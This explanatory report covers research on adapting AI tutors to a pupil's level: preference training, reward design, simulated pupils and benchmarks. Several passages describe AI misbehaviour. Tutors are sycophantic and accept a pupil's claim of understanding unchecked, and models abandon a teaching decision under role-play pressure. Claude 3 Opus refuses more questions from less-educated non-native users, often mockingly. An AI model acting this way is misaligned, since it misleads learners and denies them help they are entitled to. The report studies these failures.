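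The schools were also unusual in teaching in English and selecting pupils by an entrance exam, so their pupils were probably stronger and more alike than those in ordinary government schools. Placement may help more pupils in schools where more of them are far behind.

### Prerequisites within the syllabus in Andhra Pradesh

The southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh uses software that follows the enrolled grade's syllabus more closely than Mindspark, which mostly ignores it. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of randomised trials in economics, the state introduced the software in 2019 for grades 6 to 9 in 520 schools and gave each school 30 tablets. Before each chapter of the mathematics course, the software tests pupils for gaps in their knowledge, then gives them videos and questions on those gaps.

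With this design, the grade 8 girl would start the chapter on linear equations with her class. The test should reveal that she can't divide or work with fractions, and the program would teach her those skills before the equations. In principle, this could help with the exam problem, since she would practise old skills to learn something the exam covers. It would work best for pupils with a few gaps. A pupil four grades behind might need so much remedial work for each chapter that she never reached it, or her class might move on before she was ready.

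Researchers at the University of Chicago, led by the economist Michael Kremer, have evaluated the programme, but press reports give different figures for its effect. EducationWorld reports a randomised trial of 14,000 pupils in 120 schools from 2023 to 2025, in which pupils who used the software gained about 2.3 times as much as their peers. The New Indian Express's *Chicago varsity team lauds AP education reforms* (2025) puts the gain at 1.9 additional years of schooling in 17 months. According to Vision IAS's *Personalised Adaptive Learning in A.P. led to better math learning outcomes* (2025), pupils in grades 7 to 9 learned at nearly double the rate of their peers.

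The first two figures are compatible. If the comparison pupils learned 17 months' worth of mathematics in 17 months, or 1.42 years, an additional 1.9 years would bring the other group to 3.32 years, 2.3 times as much. "Nearly double" is a smaller effect, and may refer to different grades or a different study. The promotional brochure PAL Works (2026) labels one set of results "Study 1", which suggests there were others. In October 2025, Muralidharan and Singh wrote that early reports from the trial were highly promising, but that no working paper was public yet.

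The press reports also compare pupils "using" the software with those who did not, so their figures may not be intention-to-treat effects.

The effect in Andhra Pradesh may also be less exceptional than "1.9 extra years" suggests. In Rajasthan, Mindspark raised mathematics scores in grades 6 to 8 by 0.25 SD, as much as comparison pupils learned in 18 months, so its effect could equally be described as 1.5 extra years of schooling. If pupils in Andhra Pradesh normally learn at the same pace, 1.9 extra years would be about 0.32 SD. That would still be a large effect for a government programme, but it amounts to nearly two years partly because pupils in these grades usually learn so little in a year.

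## What preference training rewards in a tutor

Mindspark starts each pupil at her diagnosed level because its developers programmed it to, but a language-model tutor has no such rule unless someone adds one. Preference training will teach the tutor to find a pupil's level and work from there only if raters tend to prefer replies that do so.

### What the rater sees

Suppose a pupil writes, "How do I solve 2x/3 = 8?" The model produces two replies. One explains how to solve the equation, while the other goes back to fractions and asks her to shade two thirds of a rectangle. The training data record the pupil's message, both replies and which one a rater picked.

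Which reply is better depends on what the pupil can already do. *SHAPE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists every concept a question requires, including the prerequisites of its prerequisites, and accepts a direct answer only if the pupil has mastered all of them. Otherwise, the tutor should teach a concept she is missing. This pupil's message doesn't reveal whether she understands fractions, so the rater has to guess, and her question about equations makes her seem ready for them.

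Raters are mostly adults who find school mathematics easy. They choose between replies straight away and never learn whether the pupil could solve the next equation alone, which is hard to predict. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which two university students ranked tutors' replies by how likely each was to lead the pupil to a right answer. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.06, where 0 is no agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The test covered only 50 points in 10 conversations, and some of the replies may have been about equally good. Still, people who can't agree on which reply will help with the next question are unlikely to be good judges of what a pupil will learn over a term.

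### From choices to a score

The reward model gives each reply a score, u. It usually assumes that raters choose between replies a and b according to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Training finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices. If 80% of raters prefer the explanation of the equation and 20% prefer the return to fractions, the explanation's score will be higher by ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

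That gap would stay the same if the tutor were used in a grade 8 class in Rajasthan where most pupils needed to learn fractions first, because the formula uses the raters' choices and has no term for the pupils' needs.

When developers adjust the language model to raise its scores, they usually subtract a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. In theory, the best compromise between two replies is

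new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

If the model was equally likely to give either reply before training, a gap of ln 4 makes the odds 4 to 1 when β is 1, 16 to 1 when β is 0.5, and about a million to one when β is 0.1. Scarlatos and colleagues used 0.1, though they describe 0.5 as a common value for direct preference optimisation. This version of the method trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Real training stops short of the theoretical optimum, but the tutor can still almost stop giving a reply that a fifth of raters preferred.

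### Averaging over pupils the data don't describe

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If the developers train the chatbot on these users' choices, it will mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need the money.

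A pupil's level can be hidden in the same way. Suppose each rater knows one pupil well and always picks the reply that will teach that pupil most, but the data don't record the pupil's level. Suppose also that 80% of the pupils work at their enrolled grade and 20% are far behind. The tutor can explain the grade-level material, go back to a prerequisite, or ask a diagnostic question and then teach what the answer shows the pupil needs. The learning gains below are invented.

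| Reply | Gain if at grade level | Gain if far behind | Average gain | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain grade-level material | 10 | 0 | 8 | 80% |
| Ask a diagnostic question first | 9 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Return to the prerequisite | 0 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

The diagnostic question produces the largest average gain because it takes only a little of each pupil's time and never leads to a useless lesson. The reward model still ranks the grade-level explanation first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data on every pair of replies, the reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the alternatives. The explanation narrowly beats the diagnostic question for most pupils and loses badly for the rest, but each comparison records only which reply won, not by how much.

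Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each reply from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons there are.

The researchers' method, distributional preference learning, can detect the problem, though. It gives each reply a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters judged how helpful a chatbot's replies were and others judged how harmless they were. The replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two without labeling which was which.

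Using the range of scores can also make a model more cautious. Researchers took prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers and measured how often the harmful answer scored higher. In one version of the method, using the low end of each reply's range instead of its average reduced this rate from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

In the tutoring example, judging replies by the low end of the range should favour the diagnostic question, since it is the only reply that is not the worst choice for any pupil. The researchers did not test this on tutoring, and the method can't identify which pupils are behind. But a wide range of scores could be a sign that the tutor should find out more before explaining anything.

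### Putting the level in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to state the pupil's level in the prompt. This can work because preference training does not itself favour grade-level content. Suppose half the prompts say that the pupil works at grade 8 level and half say that she works at grade 4 level. If 80% of informed raters choose the equation for the first pupil and 80% choose fractions for the second, the reward model can learn to score the equation 1.39 higher for the first pupil and fractions 1.39 higher for the second.

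In *LearnLM*, Google's LearnLM Team (2024) describes training a tutor in roughly this way. Each training conversation started with a different instruction on how the tutor should teach, such as not to reveal the answer, or to move to the next topic after three correct answers. Raters judged replies by how well they followed the instruction. The team used these judgements to train a reward model, and mixed this material into the general training of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

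Instructions had to match the behaviour that followed. The team found that vague ones were counterproductive, because the model learned to ignore instructions that didn't help it predict the tutor's replies. The model would probably learn to ignore a pupil's level too if every prompt stated it but the preferred reply was always a grade-level explanation.

To evaluate the result, teachers and other education experts played pupils in 49 scenarios, and a separate group of experts compared the conversations. The average strength of their preference for LearnLM was 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 13% over the Gemini model it was based on. These are good results for following teaching instructions, but they measure experts' opinions of conversations with other experts, and no pupil took a test.

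This approach also relies on someone else to diagnose the pupil. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a later trial on Eedi's platform in which LearnLM received each pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception that Eedi had linked to it. When a pupil opens a chatbot and types a question, the prompt contains no diagnosis, so the tutor has to work out her level itself.

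### When the better lesson feels worse

Knowing a pupil's level won't help a tutor much if raters prefer lessons that feel good over lessons that teach. In the best-known evidence that these can differ, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) found that undergraduates learned more from active classes, in which they worked on problems themselves, than from lectures, but felt they had learned less.

Other studies have found mixed results on how students feel about active learning. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture courses. The study compared existing courses, so differences other than the teaching method may explain part of the gap. In a small experiment reported in *Active Learning in Research Methods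 Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomly assigned classes to collect and analyse their own data or to analyse data from elsewhere. The 39 students who completed the questionnaire showed more knowledge after the active version but were no more satisfied with it.

*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, however, reports a randomised trial in which medical students felt they learned more from active sessions than from lectures. The researchers suggest that students so far into their education may be better judges of their own learning. If that is the reason, school pupils who are years behind may be among the worst judges, although none of these studies included them.

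Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to an AI tutor. High school pupils who practised mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems than pupils who had no AI, but did worse than them on a later exam taken without GPT-4. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. Zhao and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that direct answers can erode pupils' skills. A rater who saw only the practice sessions would have had good reason to prefer the unrestricted version, even though it lowered pupils' exam results.

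Pupils often push for quick answers. In the Eedi trial, human tutors checked every message before LearnLM sent it, and 44% of their edits changed the pace, usually to avoid exasperating the pupil. They described pupils who had already found the answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still asking them to explain it. If those pupils had been the raters, preference training would have taught the model to ask fewer questions. But the tutors may have been right to step in, since a pupil who has given up isn't learning either.

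A related risk is sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear. A sycophantic tutor could accept a pupil's "I get it now" and move on without checking. The pupil would be pleased, and a rater might see a smooth, encouraging conversation, but neither would know whether the pupil had understood.

### Scoring what the pupil does next

Instead of asking raters which reply looks better, developers can score replies by what the pupil does afterwards. Scarlatos and colleagues built preference pairs this way. For each point in a conversation, they collected possible replies from human tutors, GPT-4o and two smaller models. A knowledge-tracing model predicted the chance that the pupil would answer the tutor's next question correctly, y. GPT-4o then rated the reply's teaching quality, r, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. The total score was

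s = λy + (1 − λ)r

with λ normally set at 0.5. When two replies' scores differed by more than 0.1, the higher-scoring one became the preferred reply in a training pair.

In one conversation, a pupil was trying to find the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit per half dozen for her and asked her to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asked her to divide $50 by 2. Both replies got full marks for teaching quality, but the predicted chance of a right answer was 0.59 for the first and 0.84 for the second. Their total scores would be 0.795 and 0.92, far enough apart to form a preference pair.

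Over the whole test set, the predicted chance of a right answer was 0.65 with the trained tutor and 0.49 with GPT-4o, and the two had about equal teaching quality. The predicted chance was higher mainly because the trained tutor set smaller, more concrete tasks, which nobody had instructed it to do. Such tasks should help a pupil who is behind.

But the score has a weakness, since easier questions always raise the chance of a right answer. It also gives a tutor trained to elicit right answers a reason to avoid the questions that would best reveal her level. Under the Rasch model, a question she has an 84% chance of getting right provides about half as much information about her level as one she has a 50% chance of getting right.

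The measured improvement is also only a prediction. Scarlatos and colleagues used the same knowledge-tracing model to train and evaluate the tutor, and GPT-3.5 played the students in the conversations. They acknowledge the lack of real students as their main limitation.

Predicting one answer ahead may also be too short a horizon. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, scored whole conversations instead. Their tutor, a model with 7 billion parameters, talked to a simulated pupil about a mathematics problem. After the conversation, the simulated pupil attempted the problem several times. The tutor's reward was

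reward = share of attempts solved − λ if any judge rejected the teaching

where the judges were language models that looked for helpfulness and for solutions given away.

Suppose a pupil always solves a problem when the tutor tells her the answer, and solves it 60% of the time when the tutor guides her. With λ = 0, the reward is 1 for telling and 0.6 for guiding, so training favours telling. With λ = 0.5, the reward for telling drops to 0.5, so training favours guiding.

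The trained tutors behaved much as this predicts. The table shows how much each tutor raised the simulated pupil's success rate and how often it gave away the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in problems solved (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
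| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

The trade-off was not perfectly smooth, as the tutor gave away more solutions at settings of 1 and 1.25 than at 0.75. LearnLM barely raised the simulated pupil's success rate, yet a separate reward model gave it the highest teaching score of any tutor tested. Either that reward model overrates hints that don't work, or solving the same problem a moment later is a poor measure of good teaching. There was no later test on a new problem, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

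This training also left out the case of a pupil who is years behind. The simulated pupil was always the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers chose problems that it already solved 1% to 60% of the time. The tutor could learn not to give answers away, but it never had to tell apart pupils of different levels.

### Rewarding a tutor for adapting

A more recent system varies the pupil's level and scores the tutor on how well it adapts. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks each problem into the skills it needs and maps which skills are prerequisites for others. Each simulated pupil has mastered only some of these skills and has a profile of traits such as attention and perseverance. The tutor receives only the problem and the conversation, so it has to infer what the pupil knows. The reward model also receives the pupil's state, and it scores the whole conversation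 on eight qualities, including accuracy, adaptation to the pupil and keeping the mental load manageable.

In principle, this solves the problem of hidden context. A grade-level explanation can score well with one pupil and badly with another, so the tutor can score higher by finding out which kind of pupil it is teaching.

Combining eight marks is also difficult because a mark that varies a lot between conversations can outweigh the others. Chang and colleagues therefore run several conversations with the same simulated pupil and measure each mark against its average and spread across those conversations before combining the eight. Adaptation then counts as much as accuracy even if its marks vary less.

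Training raised the tutor's adaptation score from 60.9 to 73.5 out of 100, as scored by a separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average over all eight qualities rose from 69.1 to 84.2. Experienced teachers also compared conversations without knowing which tutor was which. They preferred the trained version in 64% of comparisons and the original in 31%, and the rest were ties.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had no such training, only an instruction to teach by asking questions. They scored 90.0 and 97.3 for adaptation, and the teachers preferred both to PEARL. This suggests that a capable general model can adapt well, at least according to a judge, if asked to tutor. It doesn't mean that the training was useless, because both models are probably much larger than PEARL.

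Adapting also takes time, which the reward has to allow for. Without a penalty for long conversations, the tutor took 15 rounds per problem. The penalty cut this to about 7, and the tutor's adaptation score from the system's own reward model fell slightly, from 93.9 to 90.7. A stronger penalty might discourage the tutor from asking diagnostic questions at all.

The reward model agreed with teachers on 82% of 300 pairs of conversations, and on 69% of the closest pairs. Two earlier reward models built for tutoring agreed with them on 51% and 46%, which is about chance. A reward model can evidently learn what experienced teachers prefer, but calling a model "pedagogical" doesn't guarantee that it has learned those preferences.

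Real pupils can also supply the reward. Adak and colleagues describe a system by Chung and colleagues (2026) that used signals from pupils' work to choose the difficulty of their next exercise during a five-month high school course. Training with real pupils is slower and more expensive than simulation, and pupils lose out when the tutor tries something that doesn't work. Most training therefore relies on simulated pupils, so the tutor's lessons can match real pupils only as well as the simulation does.

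### Why weak pupils are hard to simulate

A language model that plays a weak pupil can usually answer the questions correctly. It has to conceal this ability throughout the conversation, make the mistakes a real pupil would make, and improve only when the teaching would have helped that pupil. Its earlier training makes it tend to give correct, clearly written answers instead.

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tested how closely language models imitate real pupils. They took real conversations between Eedi's tutors and middle school pupils, stopped each one just before the pupil replied, and had various models write the reply. When the real pupil made a mistake, GPT-4.1, simply told to act like a student, made the same mistake only 2% of the time. An example conversation in the prompt raised this to 3%. Even with a summary of how the pupil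 behaved in that same conversation, it reached only 19%.

No simulation could match every mistake, since a pupil might make a different one on another day. But the models also tended to err in one direction. With ordinary prompts, they gave too many right answers. They also wrote too much, about 11 words per reply in one set-up compared with 4 for real pupils, and their grammar and punctuation were too good.

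Training small models on real pupils' replies made them sound much more like pupils, but they still reproduced at most 8% of the pupils' mistakes. The models' style also hardly changed from one pupil to another, while real pupils differed widely, with some saying almost nothing and others seeming helpless throughout.

PEARL's simulated pupils do somewhat better on realism, since they give more varied kinds of reply and those with higher ability settings answer more questions correctly. Human experts could tell their replies from real ones 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The rates for two older simulators were 63.3% and 65.3%, so the improvement is small. The trained tutor also outperformed the original tutor with both older simulators, which makes it less likely that it had only learned the quirks of one simulator. All three simulators were language models, though, and may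 share the same faults.

Adults also have trouble playing weak pupils. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that Google paid contractors to impersonate students in its early work on LearnLM, but that the resulting conversations were too noisy to train on.

For a tutor that should teach to a pupil's level, the most damaging fault is a simulated pupil who learns too easily. Suppose a model plays the grade 8 girl who never understood fractions. The tutor explains 2x/3 = 8 at grade level, and after one hint the model stops simulating her confusion and solves the next equation. The tutor earns a high reward for a lesson that would have left the real girl lost. Going back to fractions would take longer and earn no more, so training favours the grade-level explanation, as the 80% of raters did.

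Simulated pupils therefore need to do more than sound like real ones. Adak and colleagues argue that researchers should also check whether they change as real pupils do after different kinds of teaching. In this case, researchers would give real pupils who are weak in fractions either the grade-level explanation or the lesson on fractions, test them afterwards, and see whether simulated pupils show the same difference between the two groups.

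## Whether language models adjust their teaching to a learner's level

Researchers have tested three ways a language model might adjust its teaching to a learner's level. It might change its wording when told the pupil's grade. It might change what it teaches, and in what order, when given a profile of what the pupil knows. Or it might work out from the pupil's mistakes that the lesson needs to change. Models do much better at some of these than at others.

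Suppose a boy enrolled in grade 8 cannot subtract negative numbers. He writes to a tutor, "I have to solve 2x + (−3) = 5. I took −3 from both sides and got 2x = 2, so x = 1. The book says 4. Can you help?" His method is sound, but he thinks 5 − (−3) is 2.

One possible reply only simplifies the words: "Think of a seesaw. Do the same thing to both sides. Take minus three away from each side. That leaves two x equals eight. Split eight in two, and x is four." The boy already knew to do the same thing to both sides. The reply completes the one step he can't do, but doesn't explain it.

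Another reply shifts the lesson to subtracting negative numbers: "Your plan works. Let's look at one step. Five take away two is three, five take away one is four, and five take away zero is five. What do you get if you take away minus one?" If he sees the pattern and answers six, the tutor can move on to 5 − (−3) and then return to the equation. If he answers four, he needs more work on negative numbers first.

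Many studies measure adaptation with readability formulas, which would miss this difference. A common one, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The seesaw reply has 32 words, 5 sentences and 36 syllables, which gives it a reading grade of 0.2. The subtraction reply has a grade of 1.8, so a benchmark that rewarded easy reading would score the seesaw reply higher.

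### Rewording for a stated grade

Early results on rewording were poor. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer 400 "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high school or graduate education. Raters then judged which audience each explanation suited, without knowing the intended one. They picked the intended audience 50% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. They did so 79% of the time for explanations that the researchers had found on websites by hand, though these covered only 40 questions. Raters thought most of GPT-4's explanations suited high school, regardless of the intended audience.

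Newer models can at least use more jargon for more advanced readers. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, asked models to answer 98 scientific questions in five versions, for a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones. The table shows how often jargon increased, as it should, from one version to the next.

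| Model | Child to teenager | Graduate student to expert | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 37% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 69% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 100% | 93% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 98% | 64% | 47% |

Panigrahi and August emphasise how inconsistent the models were, but five versions in random order would line up correctly only once in 120 tries, and most of the errors came at levels that don't matter to a school pupil. Another of their measures, the number of separate facts in the answer, also rose from the child's version to the teenager's in 82 to 92% of cases.

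This is still easier than writing for a particular grade, because a child's version with slightly less jargon than the teenager's counts as a success even if no child could read it. The questions were also research questions, such as how to trap several nanoparticles, and no rewording would make them suitable for a child.

Small models may do worse with younger pupils than with older ones. In *EduAdapt*, Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed (2025) tested open models on science questions labelled by grade, with the grade stated in the prompt. SmolLM, with 1.7 billion parameters, got 37% of multiple-choice questions right for grades 1 and 2 and 73% for grades 9 to 12. The largest model, with 24 billion parameters, got 86% right in both groups. Some of the small models' difficulty may come from the questions, which a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles. Few of those articles suit young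 children, and human reviewers rated the questions for the youngest pupils lowest.

Developers can get closer to a target grade by fine-tuning. Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom AI*, trained six versions of GPT-4o-mini for levels from grades 1–2 up to adults. These versions hit the intended reading level an average of 36 percentage points more often than prompting did. The researchers sorted the training examples and scored the results with the same seven readability formulas, so a large improvement was likely. But when 108 adults ranked six answers to the same question by difficulty, their rankings also agreed well with the intended order (a Kendall's tau of 0.76).

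The adults also noticed the limits of simple wording. One gave the lowest mark for comprehensibility to a clear explanation of part of a computer network, because young children would struggle with the concept itself. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their method adjusts the difficulty of the text but does not fully address the difficulty of the ideas. The training questions covered eight fields, from art to science, but not mathematics, where a missing prerequisite can make even a simple explanation useless.

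### Changing the lesson when given a profile

The best evidence that models can change what they teach comes from SHAPE, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues that accepts a direct answer only if the student has mastered every concept the question requires. Each of its 9,087 test cases pairs a simulated student with a linear algebra question. The researchers mapped the prerequisites among 211 concepts and gave each student gaps in knowledge, ensuring that no student had mastered a concept without its prerequisites. The tutor receives a profile of these gaps and has to decide whether to answer the question or teach something first.

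The table shows results for some of the models. The last column gives the share of replies that asked about a concept the student was missing, counting only replies that withheld the answer from a student with gaps.

| Model | Withheld the answer from students with gaps | Answered students without gaps | Asked about a missing concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 99% | 79% |
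| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 39% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 18% | 83% |
| Qwen3-80B | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| SocraticLM-8B | 5% | 98% | 86% |

Neither Qwen3-80B nor SocraticLM, a small model fine-tuned for tutoring, adapted to the student, although each scored very well in one column. Qwen3-80B withheld the answer from almost everyone, and SocraticLM gave it to almost everyone. The three largest commercial models clearly used the profile. Multiplying the first and last columns shows that GPT-5 taught towards a missing concept for about 88% of students with gaps, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 80% and Claude Opus 4.5 for 74%. GPT-5's lead is less certain because the researchers also used GPT-5 to help judge the replies.

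The models often stopped withholding the answer when students pressed for it. Zhao and colleagues added prompts that forbade the tutor to refuse or drew it into a role-play. With role-play, Gemini 2.5 Pro withheld the answer from 4% of students with gaps in their knowledge, Claude Opus 4.5 from 24% and GPT-5 from 74%.

The researchers then had a separate program decide whether the tutor should answer or teach. One model call identifies the concepts a question needs, and the program compares them with the student's profile. Under the more damaging of the two kinds of pressure, this raised how often the models withheld the answer to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 92% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 86% for GPT-5. Without pressure, every model now answered all the students who had no gaps. The failures therefore seem to come largely from models not sticking to a decision, which developers can fix without retraining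 them. Some small models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, improved just as much, but Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B barely improved and still gave the answer away more than 90% of the time.

SHAPE's students are simpler than real ones. Each has either mastered a concept or not, holds no misconceptions and never changes. The benchmark also covers only linear algebra, so it doesn't show whether a model would take a grade 8 pupil back to grade 4 arithmetic.

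Many profiles describe a learner's motivation and habits instead of what they know. In *Learning Context Matters*, Hatchett, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2026) tested whether such information changes a tutor's plan. They invented 50 calculus learners, using averages and correlations from a standard questionnaire on motivation and study strategies. One learner might like the subject but get anxious in exams and give up when the material is dull. GPT-5.2 chose the five most important teaching strategies for each learner from a list of 22, such as worked examples, guided practice and goal setting. It did this 100 times with the profile and 100 times with only the learning objective.

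The researchers compared the resulting mix of strategies with one based on the choices of two calculus instructors. Their measure was the total variation distance,

distance = ½ × Σ |model's share − instructors' share|

summed over all the strategies, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The profile moved the model's plan closer to the instructors' for all 50 learners, and by at least 10% for more than half of them. The model still relied more on worked examples and guided practice, and less on strategies aimed at motivation.

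Part of the remaining gap may come from how the researchers built the comparison. The instructors chose strategies for one characteristic at a time, such as exam anxiety, while the model planned for the whole learner and the calculus objective together. The model also had little expert consensus to match, because the instructors agreed with each other on only 2.13 of their five strategies on average. Two people choosing at random would agree on an average of 5 × 5/22, or 1.14.

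Hatchett and colleagues also removed characteristics one at a time from a profile of 23, eight of which were irrelevant, such as having two siblings. The effect of removing a characteristic was almost unrelated to its relevance as judged by the instructors (a rank correlation of 0.11, indistinguishable from zero). Some irrelevant details, including an interest in crosswords, noticeably changed the plan. Chance could account for some of this, since repeated plans for an unchanged profile would also differ a little. Still, adding everything known about a pupil to the prompt is probably a poor way to personalise a lesson. For the boy with the equation, telling the model in one line that he can't subtract negative numbers would help more than giving it a page about his study habits.

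### Noticing from the pupil's mistakes

A tutor usually has no profile of the pupil, only the pupil's messages and working. Older tutoring systems handle this with explicit rules. For example, Lynnette, which teaches linear equations, links each step to the skills it requires and gives feedback on that step. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) tested whether language models respond to the same information.

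Researchers took 75 moments from sessions in which children used Lynnette with a parent's help, and had GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3 suggest what the parent might say at each one. They then removed one item at a time from the prompt (the child's correct steps, the child's errors, the suggested next step, the hints or the skill labels) and measured how much the meaning of the suggestions changed. The only statistically significant result in 15 comparisons was that Llama3-70B's suggestions changed when the child's errors were missing (p = 0.035). Chance alone would produce about 0.75 significant results in 15 comparisons, so even this result is weak.

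However, their test could easily miss real adaptation. It required the suggestions with and without an item to differ more than randomly paired suggestions did, and most random pairs combined suggestions from different moments in the sessions. A suggestion could change from "divide both sides" to "check your subtraction" and still resemble the original more than it resembled advice on another equation. The results are therefore weak evidence for Borchers and Shou's conclusion that the models barely match the adaptivity of older systems. All three models are also now old.

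A cleaner test would keep the equation the same and vary only the mistake. The boy in the example got 2x = 2. Another pupil might correctly reach 2x = 8 and then subtract 2 to get x = 6. The boy needs to work on negative numbers, and the other pupil on what 2x means. A tutor that gave both pupils the seesaw explanation would not be responding to their mistakes.

Tutors also have to ask about what a student's messages leave out. *TeachLM* compares off-the-shelf models with human tutors who guide students through long projects. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the students' side of these conversations so that it could play the student, then had various AI tutors talk to it. Most of the AI tutors uncovered 40 to 45% of what the human tutor had learned about the same student's background. When a project required coding, human tutors almost always checked whether the student could code, while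 most models did so 50 to 80% of the time.

Two of the three researchers run Polygence, the company that supplied the conversations, so they have an interest in showing that its data improve on ordinary models. The comparison also favours human tutors because their own conversations set the 100% mark. But a tutor that starts a coding project without asking whether the student can code makes much the same mistake as one that relies on the enrolled grade. This mistake should be easy to fix because, as the researchers acknowledge, the prompt could include an instruction to ask.

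The researchers also held dozens of informal conversations with the study modes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released by 2025. When a student was confused, the study modes usually rephrased the problem instead of looking for the source of the confusion.

Records of ordinary use suggest that models mostly explain or solve problems, and rarely give a little help and leave the next step to the student. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) classified 14,637 replies to 203 students on a university course about AI by how much direct help each reply gave. More than 95% either explained something or solved the problem. This doesn't show that the replies were at the wrong level, because an explanation can be exactly what a student needs. The level of help added little to predictions of the students' exam results once the researchers accounted for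 earlier achievement and how the students behaved in the conversations.

### Adjusting to who the learner seems to be

Models may also adjust to signs of a person's background, which are a poor guide to what that person knows. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography before each multiple-choice question and varied the user's level of education, command of English and country. On questions designed to catch common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B were all less accurate for users with little education or weak English than with no biography. On science exam questions the effects were smaller, and GPT-4's accuracy did not fall significantly.

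Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Of the refusals to less educated users, 44% contained condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were exaggerated, and few pupils introduce themselves this way. But a tutor that stores details about its users could build a similar description over many conversations.

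In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 explain the same mathematics and science problems to invented Indian and American students. The reading level of the explanations differed by up to 2.55 grades between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles. Family income significantly affected the reading level in every model and both countries. Even among students at India's most selective engineering colleges, those from poor families or disadvantaged castes got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler.

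Simpler prose isn't necessarily worse, and a student who went to school in Hindi might welcome plainer English. But low income is no reason to simplify an explanation for someone who has passed one of the country's hardest entrance exams. The models showed similar bias when choosing which of five problems suited a student, so a capable student from a poor family could get easier problems as well as simpler explanations.

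It is unclear how far newer models have changed this. Gupta and colleagues tested some models released after those in the 2024 study and still found large differences by background, but they measured complexity, not accuracy. Nobody seems to have repeated the accuracy test on the latest models. Developers could check their own tutors by giving them the same incorrect working with different learner biographies, which should not change the lesson. They could then keep the biography fixed and vary the mistake, which should change it.

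### What offline benchmarks leave out

Offline benchmarks test a model without real pupils, which makes them cheap and repeatable. Many do part of the tutor's job in advance. In *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), the instructions include the student's profile, the learning objectives and the teaching principle to follow, such as giving feedback or setting a challenge. A judge then compares the tutor's reply with a reference answer. This tests whether the tutor can carry out a teaching decision, but not whether it would have made the right one.

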